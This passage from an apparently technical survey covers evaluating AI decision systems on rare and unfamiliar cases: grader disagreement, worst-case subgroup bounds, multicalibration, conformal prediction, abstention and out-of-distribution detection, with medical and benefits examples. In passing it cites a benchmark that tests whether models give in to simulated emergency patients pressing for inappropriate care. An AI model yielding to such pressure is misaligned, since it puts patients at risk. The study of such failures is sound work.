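Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for the sources of disagreement in 60,896 physician judgements of whether an answer met a given criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict physicians were overall explained just 2.4% of the variation in grades, so replacing the harshest graders would do little to reduce disagreement. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% came from how a particular physician saw a particular case, or from chance.

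Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out relevant facts or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% of cases where only the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% of those with no uncertainty. Medical uncertainty may have made little difference because physicians can agree that a good answer should admit when medicine has no clear answer. Testers could reduce disagreement by describing cases more fully, but probably not by much, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation.

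Disagreement between experts limits the score any system can reach. If two graders disagree on 22.5% of yes-or-no judgements, even the best possible set of answers would match a randomly chosen grader only about 78% to 87% of the time. The lower figure applies if all the disagreements come from cases that divide experts evenly, and the higher one if they are spread evenly across all cases.

A biopsy or a court ruling sometimes shows later who was right, but often nothing does. If a patient takes the advice and recovers, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. Two doctors may also agree on every fact but differ on whether avoiding a small risk of death justifies a painful test. In such cases, a majority vote may reflect only which values were more common on the panel. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting scores separately for cases on which experts agree and cases on which they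 don't. An answer marked wrong on an agreed case is probably a real mistake, while on a contested case the system may just have given the minority's answer.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when few people have seen the condition. A specialist who has treated four patients, none of whom had a certain symptom, can't rule out that it occurs in half of all patients. The exact version of the rule of three gives an upper limit of 53%. Adding specialists may not help much, because they may have learned from the same few published cases. Five experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent experts, according to the formula for clustered test cases.

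### Using language models as graders

Physicians can't grade millions of answers, so most large tests use a language model instead. These graders often agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. For *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three clinical experts checked 108 answers about cancer patients. On three aspects of quality, they agreed with each other 78%, 78% and 69% of the time, and with the model grader at similar rates. On HealthBench, experts agreed with each other and with the model grader 55% to 75% of the time. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues found in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, a test of how AI affects its users, that the majority of experts agreed with the model grader in 83.3% of reviewed cases.

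High overall agreement between model graders and experts can hide a failure on rare categories. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models give in to simulated emergency patients who press for inappropriate care. On the main question, whether the model gave in, a panel of three model graders matched two clinicians almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.96 and 0.94. But of the 95 conversations, one clinician labelled five as avoidance and the other labelled ten, while the model panel labelled none.

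Graders do better when the rubric contains the relevant facts. In a separate experiment with paired correct and false medical answers, Farrow and colleagues found that with general criteria, such as whether an answer was accurate, the results depended heavily on which model did the grading. The differences between graders shrank when the rubric listed specific facts to check. Someone has to know those facts to write the rubric, so for a condition that few doctors have seen, the grader may have to rely on its own knowledge, which may have the same gaps as that of the system it is grading.

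## Worst-case guarantees for groups and individuals

Test scores and expert estimates describe how often a system is likely to fail. An agency may also want a limit on the failure rate for whichever people the system serves worst, even if nobody can identify them. Such limits exist for large groups but weaken as the groups get smaller. For a single person, they mostly disappear unless the developers assume something about that person that their data can't confirm.

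### The worst-served share of people

Suppose the invented system decides 2% of its million yearly cases wrongly, which makes 20,000 mistakes. The worst-served 1% of people, 10,000 in all, could then receive nothing but wrong decisions. The worst-served 10% can't do that badly, because 20,000 mistakes among 100,000 people is an error rate of 20%. In general, for any group that makes up a share β of the population,

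error rate in the group ≤ overall error rate / β

and this limit excludes nothing once β is as small as the overall error rate.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, get a tighter figure by estimating how errors vary with people's attributes. Let μ(z) be the error rate among people with attributes z, such as an age and a region. They look for the highest average error rate in any subpopulation with a share of at least β. The answer is to rank everyone by μ(z) and average over the top β:

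W(β) = (1/β) × ∫ q(t) dt, for t from 0 to β

where q(t) is the error rate that only a share t of people exceed.

Say the invented system's error rate is 0.5% for 90% of people, 8% for another 9% and 83% for the last 1%. The overall rate is again 2%.

| Worst-served share | Error rate in that share | Limit from the overall rate alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 100% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 15.5% | 20% |

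The tester has to choose the attributes in z but doesn't have to name the groups in advance, so the method can find combinations of traits that the tester would not think to check. If z contains only age, the method averages people with epilepsy together with everyone else their age. If z contains every recorded fact and the right answer, the worst-served 2% is just the list of mistakes, and the result is no better than the simple limit.

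Test results show whether each answer was right or wrong, but μ(z), a person's chance of an error, has to be estimated. Li and colleagues use part of the test cases to fit a model that predicts it. They use the model to pick out the worst-served share of the remaining cases, and correct its estimate of the error rate in that group using the errors that occurred there. They then swap the two parts and repeat the process.

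One test of this method used data on 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ tenfold between patients. For the worst-served 5%, the squared error in the predicted dose was up to six times the average. A simple linear model did about as well as three alternatives, even on this 5%. In another test, four models classified land use in satellite photographs taken up to 2013, with accuracies of 59% to 61%. The model with the lowest average loss on these photographs was later right on 51% of photographs from 2016 to 2018, and on 31% of those from Africa. The model with the lowest loss on its worst-served share was right on 56% of the later photographs, and on 38% of those from Africa.

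Evaluators may know that a model serves some people badly without knowing how to improve it for them. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested several training methods meant to help the patient groups that models serve worst, and none consistently beat ordinary training on all the data.

The method also has too little data for very small shares. Li and colleagues' limits on the error of their estimate grow in proportion to 1/β, where β is the share. A test set of 10,000 cases contains 100 from the worst-served 1%, but on average only 0.1 from the worst-served 1 in 100,000, so any figure for that smaller share comes entirely from the fitted model's extrapolation.

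### Multicalibration

A system's probabilities can be calibrated overall but badly wrong within groups. Suppose a system gives some people a 30% chance of winning an appeal. If half of them are carers, who win 50% of their appeals, and the others win 10%, the overall win rate is still 30%.

*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, requires calibration within every group in a large collection, and the groups may overlap. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) gives a formal definition. The developers divide the scores into bands, such as 0% to 10%. For each group and band, they calculate

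gap = | average over the whole population of (score − true probability) × m |

where m is 1 for people who are in both the group and the band, and 0 for everyone else. The multicalibration error is the largest gap. To reduce it, an algorithm searches for a group and band whose scores differ too much from the recorded outcomes, shifts those scores slightly, and repeats until it finds none.

The average is taken over the whole population, so it dilutes the error in a small group. Suppose the largest gap is 0.002. If carers with epilepsy in one band make up 1% of the population, their scores could be off by as much as 0.002/0.01, or 20 percentage points. For a group that makes up 0.2%, the limit is 100 points, which doesn't rule out any error.

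Reducing the permitted error ε helps but takes far more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses a similar measure that adds up the gaps across bands. It proves that the number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/ε³ when the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. To keep the same accuracy in groups a tenth of the size, developers need an ε a tenth as large, and so about 1,000 times as many cases. If they care about only one group, they can calibrate it separately with about ten times as many cases, which is enough to include the same number of its members. Either way, the number of cases needed grows without limit as the group shrinks towards one person.

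### Certified robustness

*Certified robustness* is a proven guarantee that no change to a particular input, up to a stated size, can alter the system's output. For example, a developer might prove that no combination of tiny changes to the pixels of a chest scan would remove a diagnosis. A metamorphic test checks some altered versions of an input, whereas the proof covers every version within the stated limit. The proof doesn't show that the original output was right.

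The proof also covers only cases nearly identical to ones the developer already has. If a form has 20 yes-or-no questions, each completed form has 20 neighbours that differ from it in one answer. Certificates for 10,000 tested forms and their neighbours would therefore cover at most 210,000 of the 1,048,576 possible profiles, or about 20%. Guaranteeing neighbours the same decision would also often be undesirable, because the decision may need to change when an answer about epilepsy or caring responsibilities changes.

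### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction changes the form of a system's answer without changing the system. It produces a *prediction set*, a list of possible answers built to contain the true one with a stated probability. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026).

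The simplest version is split conformal prediction. Suppose the invented system advises people which of four benefits to claim and gives each benefit a probability. The developers set aside nine past cases, called calibration cases, that played no part in training. For each one they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the right benefit. A high score means the system did badly. In order, the nine scores are

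0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.62, 0.85

To get 80% coverage from n calibration cases, the developers multiply n + 1 by 0.8, round up, and take the score in that position. Here it is the eighth score, 0.62. A new claimant's prediction set then contains every benefit with a score of 0.62 or less, which means the system gives it a probability of at least 0.38. If the system gives her 0.50 for carer's benefit, 0.40 for disability benefit, 0.07 for housing benefit and 0.03 for a heating grant, her set contains the first two.

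The argument resembles the one behind the Good-Turing estimate. If the claimant comes from the same population as the nine calibration cases, her score is equally likely to have any of the ten possible ranks. The probability that it is among the eight lowest is therefore 8/10, and whenever it is, her set contains the right benefit. This holds however inaccurate the system is, although a poor system produces higher scores and larger sets.

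For 90% coverage, the developers would use the ninth score, 0.85. For 95%, they would need a tenth score, because the position, 9.5, rounds up to 10, but there are only nine. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) treats a missing score as infinite, so the set contains all four benefits.

The stated coverage is an average over the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns that a small calibration set can often give much lower coverage than stated. With a target of 90%, about 13% of calibration sets of nine cases give coverage below 80%.

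### Coverage on average and coverage for each person

The guarantee is also an average over people, known as *marginal coverage*. If the sets never contain the right answer for a group that makes up 1% of the population, but do for 90.9% of everyone else, overall coverage is still 90%. That group could be as large as 10% of the population if the sets were always right for everyone else. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but wrong for every patient under 25. They point out that a patient who gets an inaccurate prediction is not comforted by knowing that someone else's accurate one makes up for it.

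She would want *conditional coverage*, which means that the same guarantee holds separately for every profile. No useful method can provide this without assumptions about the population. Vovk (2012) proved a version of this result in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* and credits an earlier one to Lei and Wasserman, whose paper on the subject is *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). The theorem concerns profiles so detailed that no two people share one. If a method guarantees 90% coverage for every such profile in every possible population, each possible answer must appear in a person's set at least 90% of the time. When the answer is a number, such as a fall in blood pressure, the prediction interval is infinitely long on average.

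To see why, suppose the claimant who has epilepsy, works nights and looks after her brother is described in so much detail that nobody else shares her profile. Suppose also that there are four populations, identical except for the right answer for someone with that profile. It is carer's benefit in the first, disability benefit in the second, and a different benefit in each of the other two. A sample of 10,000 people would include nobody with her profile, so developers would see the same data in all four populations, and their method would produce the same set for her in each. To guarantee 90% coverage in the first population, the set must include carer's benefit at least 90% of the time. The same applies to the other three benefits in the other populations, so the set must contain at least 3.6 of the four benefits on average. Tibshirani and colleagues note that a method that ignores the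 data can do equally well by listing every answer 90% of the time and nothing the other 10%.

Vovk points out that the theorem doesn't apply to profiles that recur. Developers with many past cases that exactly match hers can calibrate on those cases alone. On a form with only yes-or-no questions, every profile can recur in principle, but a rare one is nearly as hard to handle as one that never recurs. If 1 in 100,000 people share her profile, a sample of 10,000 has roughly a 10% chance of including one of them. By the same argument, each benefit must be in her set at least about 80% of the time.

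### A weaker guarantee for every large group

Barber and colleagues asked whether it would help to require coverage only in groups above a minimum size, without naming the groups. This is easy to achieve by raising coverage for everyone. If the sets miss the right answer for only 0.5% of people overall, no group that makes up at least 10% of the population can have a miss rate above 5%. This is the same limit given for errors at the start of the section, applied to missed answers.

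The sets will usually be very large, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better when profiles never recur. Guaranteeing 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 1% of the population requires 99.9% coverage overall. For groups as small as 1 in 100,000, the requirement rises to 99.9999%, and developers would have to calibrate on at least 999,999 cases before the sets could exclude any possible answer.

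Barber and colleagues show that useful sets are possible if the guarantee covers only certain kinds of group, such as people whose measurements are all within some distance of a given patient's, and the collection of groups is simple enough for the number of cases. But if there are more than twice as many measurements per person as there are cases, a slightly stronger form of this guarantee is again no better than raising coverage for everyone.

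Predicting what a decision will do for someone is harder still. Tao, Zhou and Yang (2026), in *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects*, study the difference between a patient's outcome with and without a treatment. They prove that, under the usual assumptions of treatment-effect studies, any prediction set with guaranteed coverage for this difference has infinite length on average. The result holds even if the data contain no personal details. The difficulty is that nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

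### What assumptions can add

All of these impossibility results concern methods that assume little or nothing about how answers vary from person to person. Suppose a patient's blood pressure after treatment is a weighted sum of her features plus random noise, and the noise follows the same bell curve for everyone. Tibshirani and colleagues show that the textbook prediction interval then has exactly the stated coverage for every patient, including one whose combination of features no earlier patient had. The interval is

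prediction ± t × s × √(1 + h)

where t depends on the desired coverage and the number of patients, s is the estimated size of the noise, and h is larger for people whose features are unlike those in the data. An unusual patient therefore gets a wider interval, but one of finite width.

The coverage holds for her only if the assumption is true. If the drug interacts with another medicine that only she takes, the weighted sum is wrong for her, and no earlier patient's result would have revealed it. The assumption can be more reliable in benefits decisions, where it may be a written rule. If epilepsy has no effect on carer's benefit under the law, other carers' cases are good evidence about the case of a carer with epilepsy.

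If developers make only the weaker assumption that answers change smoothly from one profile to the next, they can approach conditional coverage by collecting more data. But Barber and colleagues note that this literature offers no guarantee at any fixed sample size without such assumptions.

### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

Developers can guarantee coverage for particular groups if they name them beforehand. Vovk's method calibrates each group separately, using only past cases from that group, and it needs no assumption beyond random sampling. To be able to exclude any answer, it needs enough calibration cases for the required position to exist. If α is the permitted miss rate, (1 − α) × (n + 1) must be no more than n, which gives

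n ≥ 1/α − 1

The table shows this minimum and how many people developers would have to sample, on average, to find that many group members.

| Coverage | Fewest calibration cases from the group | People sampled, if the group is 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 900 | 9,000 | 900,000 |
| 95% | 19 | 1,900 | 19,000 | 1.9 million |
| 99% | 99 | 9,900 | 99,000 | 9.9 million |

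With fewer than nine cases, the guarantee still holds, but only because every set contains every possible answer. With exactly nine, the threshold is the worst of the nine scores, so one unusual case can make the sets nearly as large.

Vovk's groups can't overlap, but a claimant can be over 50, be a carer and have epilepsy at once. Barber and colleagues handle overlaps by calculating a threshold for every sufficiently large group that a person belongs to and using the highest. This protects each group, but the sets may be much larger than necessary.

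Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, instead build each person's threshold from several amounts, one for each group she belongs to. The threshold might be 0.5 for everyone, plus 0.2 for carers and 0.1 for people with epilepsy, which makes 0.8 for someone in both groups. Their method chooses the amounts so that about 10% of the scores in each group are above the threshold. It includes the new person in this calculation by trying out possible scores for her. For a target of 90%, coverage in each group is then at least 90%, and at most

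90% + number of groups / [(n + 1) × group's share of the population]

as long as the scores have no ties. With 10,000 calibration cases and 20 groups, coverage in a group that makes up 10% of the population is between 90% and 92%. For a group of 1%, the upper limit is 110%, so nothing prevents the sets from listing every answer. If there are more groups than calibration cases, and none of them is redundant, the sets always do. A version that randomly drops some borderline answers has exactly 90% coverage in every group.

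Gibbs and colleagues tested a flexible version of the method on predictions of violent crime rates, using 650 communities for calibration and 694 for testing. Their target was 90% coverage under any weighting of the communities by the percentage of residents who were Black, White, Hispanic or Asian. Their method met the target in every case, while split conformal prediction met it only overall. Coverage also improved in the tenth of communities (about 70) with the highest percentage of each racial group, although the guarantee did not extend to those communities. But the true rate would fall outside the prediction sets too often in communities with older residents, because the guarantee did not include coverage by age.

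*Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) simulated data with four overlapping groups. Its method and the one by Gibbs and colleagues both had accurate coverage within the groups, while split conformal prediction did worse.

Small groups remain difficult for other recent methods. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (2026) combines calibration data held at several sites, which could help hospitals that each have only two or three patients with a disease. Its coverage error can still grow as the group's combined share across the sites shrinks. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) derives a limit on coverage error that is inversely proportional to the group's share, and notes that shrinking the group around one person therefore gives no direct guarantee for that person.

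### Coverage for rare answers

All of these groups are defined by features known before the decision. Developers can also ask for coverage among people who share a true answer, such as everyone with a particular rare disease. Standard methods tend to cover common answers too often and rare ones not often enough, according to *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026).

Calibrating each disease separately corrects this, but at 90% coverage, a disease with fewer than nine calibration cases has an infinite threshold, so it appears in every patient's set. If 1,000 diseases are that rare, every set has at least 1,000 entries. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, note that developers usually need most examples of a rare class for training, which leaves few or none for calibration.

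They propose two compromises and test them on photographs of plants and animals covering up to 8,142 species. The first divides the probability that the system gives a species by how common that species is. Suppose the system gives 60% to a plant that makes up 30% of all photographs and 2% to one that makes up 0.1%. The ratios are 2 and 20, so the rare plant enters the set first. If the probabilities are accurate, this ordering gives the highest possible coverage averaged over species for a given average set size. The second compromise uses a weighted average of the overall threshold and the species' own threshold. With a target of 90%, this method guarantees only 80% overall coverage, although coverage stayed close to 90% in their experiments.

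*Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* also aims for good coverage averaged over classes. Like accuracy averaged over categories, this average can be high even if some classes are never covered. With 1,000 diseases and 90% average coverage, the prediction sets could always include the correct diagnosis for 900 diseases and never include it for the other 100.

### Overlapping groups and missing cases

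Guarantees that hold for several groups separately may not hold for the people who belong to all of them. Coverage could be 90% among people over 50, among carers and among people with epilepsy, but 0% among those who are all three, as long as they make up no more than a tenth of each group. Developers could treat this combination as its own group, but they would then need nine past cases from it, and there are fewer than that for a sufficiently unusual claimant.

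Synthetic data can partly make up for a shortage of calibration cases. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) uses a large synthetic dataset to support a small real one. *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction* (Chen and Li, 2026) uses synthetic answers to learn how the system's uncertainty varies from person to person. It corrects for bias using cases that have both a synthetic and a trusted answer, then sets the final threshold using other cases with trusted answers. On eight benchmarks with numerical answers, this method substantially improved conditional coverage and made the prediction sets smaller.

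The guarantee in Chen and Li's method is still marginal, because it comes from the trusted cases. If none of those cases resembles the claimant with epilepsy, her set depends on synthetic answers that nobody has checked for people like her. A set that listed all four benefits would be less informative, but it would give the agency a reason to pass her claim to a caseworker.

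## Recognising unfamiliar cases and referring them to people

A decision system can decline to decide a case and pass it to a person, such as a caseworker or a doctor. This is called *abstention*. Testers may be unable to measure how a system will treat someone whose circumstances are missing from their data, but they can check whether it tends to pass such cases on.

### When to refer a case

C. K. Chow published the standard rule for abstention in 1970. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a referral cost c. If the system's answer has probability p of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the system should

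answer if 1 − p < c, and otherwise refer the case

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a referral cost, c, of 0.2, where a wrong answer costs 1. The system then answers when one of two options has a probability above 80%. The cost of a referral should include the reviewer's own mistakes. If a caseworker's time costs 0.05 on this scale and she gets 10% of such cases wrong, c is 0.15, and the system should answer when it is more than 85% sure.

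Raising the threshold lowers the error rate but gives people more cases to review. Suppose the invented system gets 200 of its 10,000 test cases wrong, and its confidence is fairly accurate.

| Refer cases with confidence below | Share answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No referral | 100% | 200 | 2.0% |
| 80% | 97% | 110 | 1.1% |
| 95% | 90% | 50 | 0.56% |
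| 99% | 80% | 20 | 0.25% |

Testers compare systems by plotting the last column against the second. The curve usually shows diminishing returns. Here the first 300 referrals prevent 90 wrong answers, or one for every 3.3 referrals, while the last 1,000 prevent 30, or one for every 33.

The curve comes from the test set, so, like an accuracy figure, it may not hold for circumstances missing from that set. Chow's rule also assumes accurate probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites evidence that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off, which is most likely for unfamiliar cases.

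*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for a system to abstain. A case may be ambiguous, as when a claimant's hours of care are close to the legal minimum, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. A system can be good at recognising ambiguous cases but poor at recognising unfamiliar ones.

### Confidence and distance

The simplest signal that a case is unfamiliar is the probability a classifier assigns to its answer. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) explains why this probability is unreliable for such cases. A standard classifier has to divide 100% among the classes it was trained on. If it was trained on four benefits and the right answer is a fifth, it still divides the whole 100% among those four, and may assign nearly all of it to one of them.

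*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 ways of detecting unfamiliar medical images, using classifiers for tumour cells, surgical instruments and brain scans. It used AUC, on which guessing gets 50%, to score how well each method separated these images from familiar ones. On the harder kind of unfamiliar image, which resembles the training data, using the classifier's confidence alone averaged 53%. One classifier's average confidence was 79% when it labelled familiar images as a "grasper", but 94% when it gave that label to robotic instruments from a different kind of operation.

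Methods that measured distance from the training data did better. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how features vary together. If a person is a standard deviations from the average on one feature and b on another, and the features have a correlation of ρ, then

distance² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose rent and income have a correlation of 0.9 in past claims. Someone whose rent and income are both 1.5 standard deviations above average has a distance of 1.5. Someone whose rent is 1.5 standard deviations above average and whose income is 1.5 below has a distance of 6.7. The measure can therefore pick out an unusual combination of fairly ordinary values.

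This distance averaged 79% when applied to the classifiers' internal features. A version that also used the network's early layers reached 96%, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading. That version was very good at detecting images from a different scanner or hospital, but much worse at detecting images of a different type of cell from the same scanner and hospital. The second task is closer to recognising a patient with a rare disease at a familiar hospital.

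In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied programs that identify tumours from chemical marks on DNA. They collected 33 tumours that a classifier in clinical use had misclassified, all of types missing from the training data. A neural network classified 14 of them with more than 90% confidence. Choosing tumours that had already caused errors probably makes overconfidence look more common than it is. Their detector checks whether the features a neural network extracts from a tumour's data align with those of any known type. When set to catch at least 95% of the unfamiliar tumours, it also flagged about 6.5% of familiar ones.

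Those false alarms matter a lot when unfamiliar cases are rare. If 1,000 of the invented system's million cases are unfamiliar, a detector with these rates would flag about 950 of them, along with about 65,000 familiar ones. Caseworkers would review roughly 69 claims for each unfamiliar one they found, and might well start to treat the warning as routine.

Detectors also have trouble with subtle differences. *Artificial intelligence (AI) capable of identifying uncommon gastrointestinal pathologies* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of gut biopsies by Dippel and colleagues. The best model detected unfamiliar cancers with high accuracy but missed some subtle tissue changes.

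### Uncertainty in language models

Testers can get further signals from a language model by looking at the probabilities of the words it writes, asking the same question several times to see whether the answers agree, or asking the model how sure it is. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 such methods on 583 medical cases, using Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1, both now old.

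Averaging word probabilities can overstate a model's confidence in a long medical term, because the term consists of several fragments. The model may be very unsure of the first fragment but nearly certain of the rest once it has written the first. If the first of five fragments has a probability of 0.1 and the others 0.95 each, the average is 0.78, but the probability of the whole term is only about 0.08. In the paper's example, a wrong diagnosis of anticholinergic toxicity had an average of 0.754.

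When a model gives the same answer each time it is asked about a case, the agreement can reflect its training data more than the evidence. For example, a patient who reports only a fever could have flu, a cold or pneumonia, but a model trained mostly on common illnesses may answer "flu" nearly every time.

GPT-4.1's stated confidence closely followed its average accuracy as it received more of each patient's record, with correlations of at least 0.98, but each correlation was calculated across only six levels of information. On cases from medical licensing exams, stated confidence was a poor guide to which individual answers were right.

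In *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), 20 models answered questions from 20 datasets, many of them unanswerable. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but often don't abstain when it isn't. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench doesn't separate questions with no answer from questions beyond the model's ability. An unusual benefits claim is often beyond the model's ability rather than unanswerable, because the rules determine the answer even if the model gets it wrong.

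Models can be trained to abstain, but *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that most of the apparent gain comes from better answers, and that models improve little at choosing when to abstain. Testers can check how well a model chooses by recording how many of the referred cases it would have got wrong.

### Rare cases that look common

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, and 999 of them have a common illness while one has a rare one. A system that diagnoses the common illness with 99.9% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and under Chow's rule it should answer. But it will misdiagnose the patient with the rare illness. Measuring how far the record is from the training data won't reveal the error, because the record is ordinary. Running the system repeatedly won't either, because its answers will all agree.

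Chow's basic rule treats all errors as equally harmful. But if missing the rare illness does more than 1,000 times as much harm as a referral, the system should refer all 1,000 patients. Otherwise it needs another fact to tell the patients apart. Ren and colleagues propose a method that looks up the expected symptoms of a suggested diagnosis and checks which ones the patient's record supports, contradicts or omits. In their example, a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever gets a confidence of only 30 out of 100 for appendicitis, because the record omits decisive symptoms. This could prompt a useful question, provided someone has already written down what distinguishes the two illnesses.

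A model can be overconfident on one kind of case without this showing in its average results. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was right every time in most conditions, with an average confidence of 75% to 85%. When signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression conflicted, it was right in only four of nine trials, but its average confidence was still 73%. Averaged over all conditions, the model looked too cautious. However, nine trials are very few, and neither illness is rare.

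A newer test in radiology, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and explicitly allows models to answer "I don't know". Many of the 16 models tested gave wrong findings with full confidence, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

### Unequal effects of abstention

Abstention can raise average accuracy while making a system less accurate for the people it already serves worst. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain this with a quantity called the margin, M. It equals the system's confidence when the answer is right and minus its confidence when the answer is wrong. (Confidence here is on a scale that starts at zero for a coin toss.) If the system refers every case with confidence below t, then

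accuracy on answered cases = P(M ≥ t) / [P(M ≥ t) + P(M ≤ −t)]

Suppose the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for most people and on −0.25 for a small group. Without abstention, accuracy is 84% for most people and 40% for the group. With t = 1, accuracy on the remaining, confident answers rises to 96% for most people but falls to 32% for the group. Jones and colleagues prove that a group's accuracy falls in this way for a broad family of symmetric curves whenever it starts below 50%.

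They found widening gaps on five datasets, using image and text classifiers that are now old. On photographs of faces, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the system abstained more. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, when the system answered only half of the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. On chest X-rays, the worst-served group had fluid around the lung but no chest drain or other device, much like the patients Oakden-Rayner and colleagues worried about. Accuracy for this group sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

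Training the models to do as well as possible on the group where they performed worst largely solved the problem. Accuracy then rose in every group as the system abstained more. But this training needs examples with group labels, so it can't protect a group that nobody has identified.

Later work has looked at whose cases get referred. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so they may abstain more often on those groups' cases. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that limits the error rate in every group, but it gives fewer answers to groups with more errors. An unusual claimant may therefore wait longer if the system refers the case, or receive a confident but wrong decision if it does not.

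*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) observes that researchers usually check the fairness of abstention only for broad groups. Its method abstains when the data rule out every fixed answer for a subgroup, so it doesn't penalise a subgroup just for being small. By the same logic, this rule would not trigger abstention for someone whose combination of circumstances is missing from the data, because there is no evidence against either answer.

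### Do people do better on uncommon findings?

Referring a case to a person helps only if that person does better than the system would have. A common argument is that people can learn from very few examples, so they should keep an advantage on rare cases. Agarwal, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on chest X-rays in *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail*.

Agarwal and colleagues used readings by 227 radiologists, who had no AI help and each read between 30 and 120 of 324 hospital cases. For each case, the radiologists estimated the probability of each of 79 findings. The study compared their estimates with those of two programs. CheXpert was trained to detect 12 findings using labelled X-rays, while CheXzero was trained on X-rays paired with written reports and could assess all 79. The study measured *concordance*, the chance that a radiologist or program ranks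 two cases in the same order as a panel of specialists. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Reader | Findings assessed | Average concordance |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 79 | 0.58 |
| CheXzero | 79 | 0.67 |
| CheXpert | 12 | 0.72 |

The 12 findings that CheXpert could assess made up less than 60% of all positive findings. If it had to guess the other 67, its average score would fall below 0.54. Among those 12, CheXpert did much worse on the less common findings and the radiologists did slightly worse, while CheXzero's results depended less on how common a finding was. CheXzero beat the radiologists at every level of prevalence. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that this is evidence against humans having an advantage on rare cases, at least in reading chest X-rays.

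The comparison may be unfair to the radiologists, though. Concordance counts a tie as half a point, and a radiologist can reasonably give a rare finding a probability of zero in nearly every case. A radiologist who ties on 80% of pairs and ranks 90% of the rest correctly scores only 0.58. A program that gives finely graded scores rarely ties. For 45 of the findings, the panel never judged the finding more likely than not, so the results give little evidence about who would recognise a clear example. Agarwal and colleagues also note that ranking cases isn't the same as diagnosing them, and that some of their conclusions change with a different measure.

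Other comparisons suggest that people and programs fail on different cases. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) found that radiologists did not consistently beat algorithms on average, but beat all eight leading ones on a large subset of X-rays. In *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, one AI system was much more likely to miss large lung masses. One radiologist was much more likely to miss nodules when the scan also showed consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or other material.

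Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, chose 50 difficult scans, each with a single clear diagnosis. Radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* later reported a score of 57% for that model. These cases were not necessarily rare, because both radiologists who selected them had seen such cases within the previous five years.

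### Measuring the whole arrangement

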